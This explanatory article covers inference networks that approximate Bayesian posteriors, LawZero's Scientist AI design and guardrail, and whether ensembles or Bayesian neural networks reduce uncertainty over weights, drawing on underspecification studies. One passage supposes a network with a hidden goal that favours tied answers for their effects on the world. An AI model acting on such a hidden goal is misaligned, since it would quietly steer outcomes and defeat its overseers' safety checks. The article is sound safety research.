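# Uncertainty over the weights of neural networks that output Bayesian posteriors

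## What it means for a network to output Bayesian posteriors

Bayesian inference turns evidence into probabilities. It weights each candidate explanation by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it accounts for the data, then averages the explanations' predictions. The exact calculation is infeasible for all but small problems, so researchers train *inference networks*, which are neural networks that output an approximation of the Bayesian probability of the answer to any query.

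The idea matters in AI safety because Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and LawZero, the non-profit organisation he founded, want to build a highly capable AI system around an inference network, which estimates probabilities and has no goals. Much of their case for the system's safety relies on the exact Bayesian answer, which has a single value for each query. But engineers can only run a trained network, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are one of many settings that reach about the same training loss. Researchers do not yet know how many of the assurances that hold for the exact answer also hold for one such network, or whether averaging over many such networks would recover the rest.

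### Two theories that fit the same data

Suppose the operator of a chemical plant wants to know whether heating a tank to 70 °C would cause a runaway reaction. The plant's records cover twenty runs, all below 60 °C and none with a runaway. Under theory A, a side reaction takes over above 65 °C, and the probability of a runaway at 70 °C is 0.98. Under theory B, there is no such side reaction, and the probability is 0.02. The two theories describe the same chemistry below 60 °C, so they fit the records equally well.

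The *prior* P(T) is the probability of a theory T before anyone looks at the data D. The *likelihood* P(D | T) is the probability of those data if the theory is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by a constant that makes the results add up to one. The outcome is the *posterior*, the probability of the theory in the light of the data:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) P(T) / Σ P(D | T′) P(T′), where the sum runs over all theories T′.

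If A and B each have a prior of 0.5, and each gives the twenty runs a probability of 0.08, then each has a posterior of 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.5. But the operator's question is about the tank, and its answer is the *posterior predictive*, which is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors.

P(runaway | D) = 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.5

The prior matters here because the data cannot break the tie. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a prior that falls exponentially with a theory's length in bits. If each extra bit halves the prior, and theory B is one bit longer than theory A, the weights become 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, and the probability of a runaway rises to 0.66. This probability depends on the language used to write the theories, since that determines their lengths, and the paper leaves the choice of language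 open.

A tie like this is also the paper's main example of why the Bayesian approach should be safer. A training method that keeps only one best-fitting theory would return 0.98 or 0.02, and the records don't determine which. If the plant's rule is to go ahead whenever the risk is under 5%, the operator would go ahead with an output of 0.02 but not with the average of 0.5. According to Bengio and colleagues, ordinary training objectives don't prevent this arbitrary choice, because a learner scores equally well whether it puts all its probability on one explanation or spreads it over several. Bengio had already made this complaint about the most advanced AI systems in an earlier essay, *AI Scientists*, saying that their networks could implicitly rely on one of the many theories compatible with the data.

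### Replacing the sum with a trained network

With two theories, the sum has two terms. Any realistic problem has too many theories to list, and each leaves open many facts that the question does not mention. Bengio and colleagues use the example of wet grass. The probability that grass is wet, given rain, is easy to work out, but the probability of rain, given wet grass, requires a sum over every combination of other ways the grass could have become wet, such as snow, sleet or a sprinkler. A hundred unstated yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰.

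Older methods sample explanations instead of computing the full sum. The best known, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves step by step through the space of explanations and visits each roughly in proportion to its probability. It must be rerun for every new data set, and it can stay near one cluster of good explanations for a long time without reaching an equally good cluster far away.

*Amortized inference* does the heavy computation once, in advance, by training a network. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reviews the approach and compares it to the large language model BLOOM, which took more than a million hours of processor time to train but can then generate text on a single processor. In the simplest form of training, a computer draws a theory from the prior, simulates data from that theory, and simulates the answer to a question.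 The network receives the data and the question, but not the theory, and outputs a probability q that the answer is yes. The training program compares q with the simulated answer, adjusts the weights slightly, and moves on to the next simulated case.

Nobody computes a posterior anywhere in this procedure. That the network nevertheless ends up approximating one is due to the way the program scores it. The *log loss* is −log q when the answer is yes and −log(1 − q) when it is no, so a confident wrong output costs a great deal. Let p be the true probability of yes, given the data and the question. The expected loss of the output q is then

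L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

and its derivative is

L′(q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

For p strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected loss has exactly one minimum, at q = p. If p is 0 or 1, the loss keeps falling as q approaches p. The average loss over all queries is therefore smallest when every output equals the p for its query.

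In the simulated cases, p is the posterior predictive. Among the simulated plants whose records match the operator's, half run on theory A and half on theory B, because the two theories have equal priors and produce such records equally often. A runaway follows in half of all the matching plants, so the output with the lowest expected loss is 0.5. The *target posterior* is the exact value that the network is trained to approximate, and the prior and the data completely determine it.

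Log loss is the simplest scoring rule that works, but others work too. Shreshtth and colleagues note that under squared error the best output is the posterior mean of the quantity being predicted. They also warn that amortized inference loses accuracy when real data arise differently from the simulated data. Methods that start afresh on each data set do not have this weakness.

### The Scientist AI design

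In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a system designed to explain and predict without acting. It has two parts. A *world model* generates causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability. An *inference machine*, which is an inference network in the sense above, takes a question and a candidate answer and outputs the answer's probability. It can be trained on examples simulated from the world model. The system can also serve as a *guardrail* for an AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

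LawZero restated the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which calls the network the Predictor. An Explainer proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate, and a Scaffold of ordinary code controls what is released. The training data separate measured or proven facts from claims, so "the Earth is flat" enters only as a record that somebody wrote it. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its outputs.

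The guardrail compares the risk of releasing an output with the risk of withholding it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would yield a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number leads to harm, and the Scaffold returns no prediction.

### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty over weights

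The 0.5 in the plant example reflects *uncertainty about the world*, which is the spread over theories and outcomes in the target posterior. Computing that posterior exactly would also give 0.5. *Uncertainty over weights* is uncertainty about which of the many comparable networks that training could have produced best approximates the target posterior.

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that most earlier work combining deep learning with Bayesian methods tried to represent a posterior over a network's weights. They instead propose using one network to generate a distribution over causal theories, "not a distribution over neural networks". The weights of that network are a *point estimate*, a single chosen value used in place of a distribution over values. The design therefore averages over theories A and B, but not over the different networks that might have done the averaging.

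Two established techniques use many settings of the weights instead of one. An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several networks, called its *members*, which are usually trained from different random starting points. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights and predicts by averaging its outputs over that distribution.

Neither would matter if training always reached its optimum. The 2026 paper requires a training objective that is zero for the target posterior and positive for every other set of answers, so any two networks at zero loss would give identical answers, however much their weights differed. But no finite training run reaches that optimum. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues conceded that the trained network "will not be a global optimum". In 2026 Bengio and colleagues add that after finite training the Predictor may be overconfident on rare queries.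 Under some assumptions, they also bound the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

A low average loss does little to rule out such queries. Suppose a network outputs 0.02 for the operator's question, where the target is 0.5. The Bayesian average over theories was supposed to prevent this error. The network's expected log loss on that question exceeds the minimum by about 1.27, but if questions of this type make up one in 100,000 of the training examples, the average loss rises by only about 0.00001, which is too little to notice on a training curve.

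An output of 0.5 can also be wrong, and the operator can't tell this from the number alone. Suppose the operator heats a small sample to 70 °C in the laboratory, where each theory assigns a runaway the same probability as it does in the tank, and no runaway occurs. This result had a probability of 0.02 under theory A and 0.98 under theory B, so Bayes' rule lowers the posterior of theory A from 0.5 to 0.02. The new probability of a runaway in the tank is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.04.

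| | Target posterior | Well-trained network | Network that ignores laboratory tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the test | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

Both networks are right before the test. After it, the 0.5 in the last column comes from a failure to learn what laboratory tests imply, not from balanced evidence. An operator who sees only that output cannot tell it from a well-founded 0.5.

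### What more data reduces and what more computation reduces

The laboratory test removed most of the *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty about the world that comes from having too little data to identify the right theory. Some uncertainty would remain even if the operator knew that theory B was right, because theory B still leaves a 2% chance of a runaway. A Scientist AI would leave it to people to seek out such a test. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two theories that fit all past observations equally well, and says that the system averages across both, with no drive to settle the matter by experiment.

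The network in the last column of the table has the data it needs but lacks training in how to use them, so no laboratory test would help it. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty *computational uncertainty* because more computation reduces it, for instance through further training on simulated examples. Only computing power limits the number of these examples, so the 2025 paper can claim that more computation brings the outputs closer to the target even without new data.

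Computational uncertainty is broader than uncertainty over weights, which covers only the part that appears as differences between networks. If all networks of a certain size are too small for some calculation, they may all err in the same direction. More computation would then reduce the error, but comparing the networks would not reveal it.

The 2025 paper describes two ways in which limited training goes wrong. First, the network may have found the right region of theories but have the details slightly off. To handle this, Bengio and colleagues suggest a confidence interval around each output and a more cautious threshold. With a limit of 5%, an output of 4% that could be off by three points should block the action. Second, the network may miss a good theory altogether. If training never turned up theory A, the network will output 0.02 for the plant, and an error estimate based on the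 theories it did cover would probably be small. Bengio and colleagues propose supplying the system with all existing human theories, but they acknowledge that only a search through every possible theory could guarantee that none is missing.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also propose asking the network about the target posterior itself. "The posterior probability of a runaway lies between 0.4 and 0.6" is a mathematical claim, so given the prior and the data it is either true or false, even if nobody has done the calculation. With enough computation, the Predictor's output for this claim should be close to 0 or 1, and a value in between would be a sign of computational uncertainty. However, this output comes from the same weights as the first one, so a network that never learned what a laboratory test implies could easily be confidently wrong about this claim too.

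A bound on the Predictor's error, obtained from some other source, would settle the matter. If the Predictor's output is within δ of the target, then an output between 0.4 + δ and 0.6 − δ guarantees a target between 0.4 and 0.6. The argument in the 2026 paper assumes such a δ, and the paper leaves the measurement of computational uncertainty to future work.

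## Why many different networks reach the same training loss

The bound δ would be unnecessary if training produced the target posterior exactly. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues claimed that, given the world model, every query has one correct probability, and that a network at the *global optimum*, the lowest loss that any weights could reach, outputs exactly that probability. They count this as a safety property. Suppose several answers to a query tied for the lowest loss. A network with a *hidden goal*, meaning a tendency, not specified by its designers, to favor some answers for their effects on the world, could then favor one of the tied answers without raising its loss. If only one answer reaches the minimum, giving any other answer would raise the loss.

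Bengio and colleagues allow one exception, which is when the condition X is impossible. The probability of Y given X is the ratio P(X and Y) / P(X), and both parts are then zero. For example, any output from 0 to 1 satisfies the training objective for the probability of a runaway given that the tank is both full and empty. They propose to keep contradictory questions away from the network.

A larger limitation, as Bengio and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper, is that real training stops short of the global optimum. Uniqueness also applies only to the network's answers, because the paper defines the Predictor as a function that assigns a number to each query, without mentioning weights. So two networks with about the same loss can differ in three ways. They may have different weights that produce the same answers, disagree on queries that never came up in training, or disagree on queries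 that came up too rarely to affect the average loss.

### Rearranged weights that give the same answers

Take a toy network with one input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by an incoming weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by an outgoing weight and adds the two products. With incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1, the output is

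f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x.

Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights, changes every number in the weight list but only reorders the sum, so the output is still x. A layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! ways, or about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ for 1,000 neurons. Rescaling gives infinitely many more sets of weights with the same output. For example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves its contribution unchanged.

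All these weight settings have the same loss because they are the same function. *Marginalizing over weights*, which means averaging the predictions of many weight settings, each weighted by its probability, therefore gains nothing from them. The average of x and x is x. (Averaging the weights themselves would be a mistake here. The swapped network has incoming weights −1 and 1 and outgoing weights −1 and 1, so the averaged weights are all zero, and so is the output for every x.)

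A large distance between two networks' weights is therefore poor evidence that the networks behave differently. The important property for an ensemble is *functional diversity*, the extent to which its members give different answers to the same inputs.

### Queries that never came up in training

The training loss is an average over training queries. Let f(x) be the share of training examples whose query is x. If f(x) is zero, the network can give any answer to x without changing the loss.

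Bengio and colleagues (2026) exclude this case by assumption, because their requirement for the training objective covers every query in a fixed family. The log loss minus its minimum meets this requirement if every query in the family has some chance of appearing in training. But a training run uses a finite sample. If each example has a one-in-a-million chance of being a certain type of query, a run of a million examples contains none of that type with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

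A longer run would probably include that type, but no run can include every possible query. Training on all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of a hundred yes-or-no facts would take about 40 trillion years at a billion combinations per second. The network's answer to almost every possible query therefore depends on how it *generalizes*, meaning how it extends the patterns in its training queries to new ones.

Even a model with only two adjustable numbers can fit the sampled data well in several ways that give different predictions elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a simulated epidemic. The two numbers are the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and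 the early case counts determine only this difference. For example, growth is 0.1 per day both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 days and when β = 1.1 and D = 1 day. But in the model, infections peak at about 15% of the population with the first pair of values and 0.4% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the fitting program's starting value of D.

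In a Bayesian treatment of the epidemic, the target posterior would average over these pairs, but a single inference network does not average over its own weights. If two weight settings give the same output on every sampled query but different outputs on an unsampled one, chance details of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, determine which one the operator gets.

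### Large errors on rare queries

A network can also be badly wrong on queries that did appear in training. The expected log loss L(q) is lowest when the output q equals the target p, so subtracting L(p) gives the excess:

D(p, q) = L(q) − L(p) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the output from the target. It is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. Over the whole training distribution, the excess loss is the average divergence,

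excess loss = Σ f(x) D(p(x), q(x)), where the sum runs over all queries x.

The frequency f(x) multiplies each error, which is why one wrong answer about the chemical plant barely changed the average loss. A larger error on a rarer query can cost even less. Suppose the target for some type of query is 0.5 and the network outputs 0.001. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, the divergence is

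0.5 ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.999) ≈ 3.107 − 0.346 ≈ 2.76 nats.

If this type makes up one in a million training queries, it adds about 0.0000028 nats to the average loss.

A second network can have about the same excess loss, 0.0000028 nats, by being slightly off everywhere. This happens, for example, if every target is 0.5 and the network always outputs 0.4988. This harmlessly imprecise network can't be told apart by training loss from the first, which is dangerously wrong on one query in a million.

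Real training runs stop much further from the optimum than this. A network whose average loss is 0.01 nats above the minimum could make errors as large as the example's on about one query in 280, if it were exact on all the others. Making the error more extreme also adds little to the loss, since an output of 0.000001 instead of 0.001 raises the divergence only from 2.76 to about 6.2 nats.

Measuring the average loss carefully would not expose the problem either. If the loss varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, an evaluation needs about 30 billion independent examples before the random error in the average falls to 0.0000028 nats. The minimum is also unknown, because computing the average of L(p) requires the targets. Some of the training methods that Bengio and colleagues propose have a loss of exactly zero at the target, so their minimum is known. But any loss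 averaged over training queries still gives little weight to errors on rare queries.

The designers of an inference network can address this problem by choosing which cases to simulate, an option that designers of ordinary networks often lack. Bengio and colleagues point out that simulated examples can cover high-risk situations that are rare in real data, and that training can concentrate on cases where the current approximation is poor. Raising a query type's share from one in a million to one in a thousand raises the contribution of the error above to the average loss from 0.0000028 to 0.0028 nats, without changing the target. But a person or a search program has to find the query type first. The error is then easy to confirm, because in ten simulated examples of that type, about five answers would be yes, whereas the network's outputs imply an average of 0.01.

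Bengio and colleagues (2026) accept that training may pass through dangerous networks with positive loss. Their safety argument relies on such networks being rare among all networks with about the same loss.

### The 2020 study of underspecification

The calculation shows only that networks with nearly equal losses could behave very differently. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether they do, using networks for image recognition, medicine and language. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on new data from the same source as the training data.

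They trained the same model several times, changing only a small detail, usually the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. They checked that the resulting networks scored about the same on the standard test, then ran *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. If the networks' scores varied widely on a stress test, training had not determined that behaviour.

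For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and made 30 copies that differed only in the final stage of training. The stress tests were corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings. The table gives the mean accuracy across copies, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

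| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test. A copy's standard score was also a poor predictor of its score on corrupted images. The copies differed more in their individual answers than in their average scores. Two of them disagreed on 16% of the standard test images and on 51% of the ObjectNet images. Part of that gap comes from the kinds of object in ObjectNet, since the copies disagreed on 24.5% of the standard images of those kinds.

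The medical results are closer to the case of an inference network, because they concern probabilities and decisions. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared the *calibration* of two copies, which is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. It was nearly identical on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different on a fifth type that the training data lacked. In another experiment, they tested two networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records and differed only in their seeds. When they altered the time of day and the selection of laboratory tests in the records, both networks changed some of their decisions about whether to raise an alarm, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

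In language models, the effect began in the first stage of training. The team trained five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, and then trained 20 separate versions of each to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 networks had similar test scores, between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The team also replicated other groups' earlier findings that language models with similar scores on standard tests differ widely on stress tests of logical inference between sentences.

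Some of the evidence is weak. For example, the results for a network that classifies skin conditions are exploratory, and chance could explain most of the variation between skin types. But D'Amour and colleagues argue that their method understates the problem, because in most cases they varied only the seed and not other arbitrary choices, such as the learning rate.

A more important limitation here is that these networks learned from fixed sets of real data, which may not determine the right answer for a new camera or a pixelated photograph. Some of the disagreement therefore reflects uncertainty about the world. For inference networks, more training on simulated examples should shrink the disagreement. The study shows that networks with equal average scores can give very different answers, but it doesn't show how much the answers of well-trained inference networks would differ.

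### Which of these differences averaging can reduce

Averaging the outputs of networks with different weights changes nothing if the weights are just rearrangements that compute the same function. Averaging can help with both unsampled and rare queries if the networks make different errors. For example, if the target is 0.5, outputs of 0.2 and 0.8 average to the correct value, but if every network outputs 0.001, the average is also 0.001. Members of a typical ensemble have the same network design, the same simulator and the same low frequency of the query in training, so they may make the same errors.

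A theoretical result in the 2020 study gives some reason to expect different networks to make different errors. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network whose first layer has random, fixed weights. Two such networks with different random weights have the same average error on ordinary data. But a small shift of the inputs, chosen to harm one network, can triple its error while leaving the other's almost unchanged. Averaging over many networks would dilute this kind of error.

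The same team nevertheless doubts that averaging is the best response to underspecification. Averaging the predictions of their ResNet-50 copies raised accuracy on both the standard test and the stress tests. But on the stress tests, the average needed more copies to beat the best single copy, and on pixelated images it failed to do so even with all 50. They explain that averaging should only help on the standard test because all the copies are good at it, whereas some copies are bad on a stress test. They would rather select networks that meet the application's requirements, and they note that one could then average over those networks.

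The comparison favours selection, because finding the copy that does best on pixelated images requires testing the copies on pixelated images. An operator can select this way for any behaviour somebody has thought to test. If a query type makes up one in a million examples and nobody has identified it, the operator has no test to select on but can still use averaging.

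## The argument for averaging over weights and the objections to it

An operator who has no test for an unknown weakness can still train several networks and average their outputs. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Several weight settings fit the training data about equally well.
2. The resulting networks disagree on some queries.
3. Running only one of them ignores that disagreement.
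4. The operator should therefore average over them.

Repeated training runs by D'Amour's team support the first two statements for ordinary image and language networks. The argument is weaker in several places for inference networks, because the prior and the data already determine the right answer to every query.

### The Bayesian form of the argument

The fullest version comes from Bayesian deep learning, the field that applies Bayes' rule to the weights of neural networks. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, treat each weight setting w as a hypothesis about the training data D. Bayes' rule gives each setting a posterior probability p(w | D), proportional to its prior times the probability it assigns to the training answers. The prediction of an answer y for an input x is then

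p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

This is the posterior predictive from the plant example, with weight settings in place of theories. Wilson and Izmailov call the equation uncontroversial because it follows from the basic rules of probability.

They see ordinary training as a crude way to compute the same integral, because it puts all the posterior probability on one best setting. One network does about as well as the full integral if all the settings with substantial probability give the same prediction. But Wilson and Izmailov argue that modern networks usually have too little data to single out one setting, and that many good settings generalize differently.

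*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) explains why averaging matters more here than the prior. A flat prior favours no weight setting over any other, so it does not change which setting fits best. Using a flat prior and then keeping only the best setting is therefore the same as ordinary training.

The integral is too large to compute exactly, so researchers usually average the network's outputs over a few weight settings drawn from an approximate posterior. Wilson and Izmailov count ensembles as another approximation, often a better one, because separate training runs tend to end in different regions of good weights. In their view, an accurate average requires good networks that compute different functions, but these needn't be faithful draws from the posterior.

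### What averaging always gives

One benefit of averaging holds whatever the prior and however the networks were trained. Let M members output the probabilities q₁, …, q_M for the answer yes, and let q̄ be their average. The function −log is *convex*, which means that a straight line between two points on its curve never runs below the curve. Therefore

−log q̄ ≤ (1/M) Σ (−log q_m).

The left side is the average's log loss when the answer is yes, and the right side is the members' mean log loss. Replacing each q_m by 1 − q_m gives the same inequality for the answer no. Since the inequality holds for both answers, it also holds for the expected loss on any query and for the total loss over any set of queries. Averaging therefore never has a higher expected log loss than picking a member at random.

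Suppose two networks output 0.01 and 0.60 for the probability of a runaway reaction in the tank. The table gives the log losses in nats.

| | Output | Loss if a runaway occurs | Loss if none occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First network | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| Second network | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Mean of the two losses | | 2.56 | 0.46 |
| Average of the two outputs | 0.305 | 1.19 | 0.36 |

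In both columns, the average's loss is lower than the mean of the two networks' losses but higher than the better network's loss. If the target is 0.60, the second network's expected loss is 0.67 and the average's is 0.86. The average does better than both networks only when the target is between about 0.09 and 0.45. However, its loss exceeds the best member's by at most log M, or 0.69 nats for two networks, because q̄ is at least 1/M times any member's output.

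The inequality also doesn't apply to yes-or-no decisions, because their loss is not a convex function of the output. Suppose the target is 0.06 and the two networks output 0.06 and 0.01. Under the plant's 5% rule, the operator should not heat the tank. Picking a network at random gives the right decision half the time, but using the average, 0.035, always gives the wrong one.

### Splitting the uncertainty of an average

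The number 0.305 does not reveal that one output was close to zero and the other above one half. A standard decomposition recovers this information. The *entropy* of an output q,

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q),

is zero for an output of 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats at 0.5. With D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the entropy of the average is

H(q̄) = (1/M) Σ H(q_m) + (1/M) Σ D(q_m, q̄).

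The first term is the members' mean entropy, and the second measures their disagreement. For the two networks above, this gives 0.6150 = 0.3645 + 0.2505, so disagreement makes up about 41% of the total. Two networks that both output 0.305 would have the same total entropy but no disagreement.

The meaning of the two terms depends on the kind of network. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) describes the usual interpretation for classifiers, in which each network's probabilities represent randomness that no amount of data would remove, and the variation between networks represents a lack of knowledge about the world.

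An inference network should already average over theories, so its own entropy should include both kinds of uncertainty about the world. Disagreement between ensemble members then measures part of the computational uncertainty. More training should reduce the disagreement (0.2505), whereas a laboratory test is the natural way to reduce the networks' own entropy (0.3645). A single network cannot provide this split, and an ensemble's split misses errors that all its members share.

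### The prior has to choose between equally good fits

The first step of the argument creates a difficulty for the last one. If several weight settings fit the data equally well, the data give no reason to favor one over another. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues state that if every setting the prior allows has the same likelihood c, the posterior is proportional to the prior times c, and so equals the prior.

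If the two networks in the example fit equally well, equal priors give an average of 0.305, a prior of three to one in favour of the first network gives 0.1575, and the reverse gives 0.4525. Averaging replaces an arbitrary choice of network with a choice of prior that may be just as arbitrary. This arbitrariness is milder, however, because only a prior above 93% on the first network would bring the average below the plant's 5% limit.

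The main result of Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues is that an ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging under a prior learned from the data. They consider an idealized method that fits the prior and the posterior together. It reaches its optimum exactly when the two are equal and put all their probability on weight settings with the highest possible likelihood. An ensemble whose members all reach this maximum likelihood meets the condition, but so does a single network that reaches it, because a distribution can put all its probability on one setting. The result therefore makes ensembles Bayesian in a sense, but gives no reason to prefer an ensemble to a single network.

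Choosing a sensible prior directly is hard because nobody has beliefs about individual weights. In *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in *simulation-based inference*, which uses networks trained on simulated data to estimate the unknown parameters of a scientific simulator. They require, for example, that the regions to which a network assigns 90% probability contain the true parameter in 90% of cases. The usual prior, an independent normal distribution for each weight, generally fails this test even before training. On one benchmark, none of the normal priors they tried passed.

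Their solution is to choose the distribution over weights by the outputs it produces. A network that has learned nothing should return the prior probability of each parameter value, so they adjust the distribution until the average over untrained networks comes close to doing this. In the plant example, where theories A and B are equally likely, that average should be 0.5. This makes the average calibrated from the start but does not make it informative, because a system that ignored the plant's records and always gave the prior probability would pass the same test.

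### Simulated examples as evidence about the weights

*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* describes the spread of the weight posterior as uncertainty about which weights are correct, given limited data. A network that classifies photographs learns from observations of the world, whereas an inference network learns from simulated examples, which add no information about the world beyond what the prior and the real data already contain. With unlimited computing power, one could compute the target posterior directly and would not need a weight posterior.

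Such a posterior therefore conditions on the finite list of simulated examples used in training. Delaunoy and colleagues take this approach for simulators that require so much computation that scientists can run them only tens or hundreds of times. They point out that, with so few examples, many networks fit the training data equally well but give very different predictions on new cases.

A Scientist AI could generate far more examples. To see how this affects the weight posterior, suppose two networks differ only on a query type that has a frequency of one in a million and a target of 0.5. The first network outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0.001. Each example of that type favours the first network by 2.76 nats on average, so with equal priors the expected log posterior odds in its favour after N examples are 2.76 × N/10⁶.

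| Simulated examples | Odds in favour of the accurate network |
| --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 to 1 |
| 10,000,000 | about a trillion to 1 |

The weight posterior thus stays spread out only where queries are rare relative to the number of examples. If some setting of the weights can produce the target's answers, the posterior concentrates on such settings as the number of examples grows, and averaging then changes nothing. Wilson and Izmailov note that when the right solution lies outside the range of a model, its posterior concentrates on a wrong one. The members would then agree more and more closely on an error.

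When the problem is a shortage of examples, training one network for longer is also a better use of computation than averaging over several. Training five networks on a million examples each takes about as much computation as training one network of the same size on five million. Suppose, generously, that a single example of the rare query type is enough to learn the right answer. Each of the five networks has a 37% chance of never seeing one, so on average about two of them still give the wrong answer and pull the networks' average away from 0.5. The network trained on five million examples has only a 0.7% chance of never seeing one. Bayesian neural networks may make the shortage worse, since *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) warns that they can need orders of magnitude more simulated data to match the predictive power of standard methods.

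### When the average is the best answer

Disagreement among the members justifies averaging only under another assumption, that exactly one member is right about a query. If w_m is the probability that member m is the right one, then averaging is correct, because the overall probability of yes is Σ w_m q_m and outputting that value minimizes the expected log loss.

However, imperfectly trained networks can all be wrong. If the target in the example is 0.9, the average of 0.305 is much further off than the second network's 0.60. In that case the disagreement is still a useful warning, but the average is a poor answer.

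An operator who takes answers from a single network can also take disagreement into account. The operator could train five networks, use one for the answers, and withhold any answer on which the other four differ widely from it. An operator who sees only the average cannot see how much the networks disagree, any more than one who sees only a single network's output. How to use the individual outputs in decisions about harm is a separate question.

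### Why the Scientist AI uses a single network

Bengio and colleagues chose a distribution over theories rather than over networks because of where observations enter their system. They argue that describing how the world works takes much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on about one page of code, but playing well takes a large network, which AlphaGo could train on games generated from those rules. Physical laws are also short, but predicting a molecule's properties from them can take enormous computation.

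If this is right, real observations only have to identify the theories, and any ambiguity they leave is between theories, which a distribution over theories represents directly. Bengio and colleagues add that a world model without this uncertainty would be dangerous to learn from. A search for good plans could exploit the model's rare errors and find what they call "false treasures", which exist in the model but not in reality. They also expect that people will be able to read and check theories written as causal statements, unlike network weights.

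These are good reasons to represent uncertainty about the world through theories, but uncertainty remains over the weights of the network that proposes the theories and of the network that answers the queries. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* describes ordinary training as picking one of the competing explanations, and even gives different neural networks that fit the data equally well as an example of such explanations.

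In the same essay, Bengio says the most serious error is missing a theory, which sampling from the network does not reveal. But once something else proposes the theory, a program can measure the error and correct the network. Several networks could therefore be useful without averaging, because each could propose theories for the others to check. If each of five networks had an independent 50% chance of missing a theory, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. Networks of the same design are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure would be higher.

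Disagreement within an ensemble could also help set the confidence intervals that the 2025 paper proposes for smaller errors. The design could therefore include an ensemble that measures error, even though the paper does not propose averaging over weights.

### The regress

Nobody can compute the posterior over a large network's weights exactly, and another objection is that the approximations are themselves point estimates. *Variational inference*, one common approximation, adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution to bring it as close as possible to the true posterior. If it gives every weight its own mean and standard deviation, a network with a billion weights needs two billion fitted numbers, and those numbers are a point estimate. Another training run might have found different ones, and averaging over the alternatives would require a distribution over distributions, with fitted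 parameters of its own. Ensembles have the same problem, since other random seeds would have produced a different ensemble.

The regress is harmless if the arbitrary part of the answer shrinks at each level. Suppose a member's output differs from the target by b + e, where b is an error that all members share and e is a random error that depends on the seed. If the random errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the mean squared error of the average of M members is

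b² + σ²/M.

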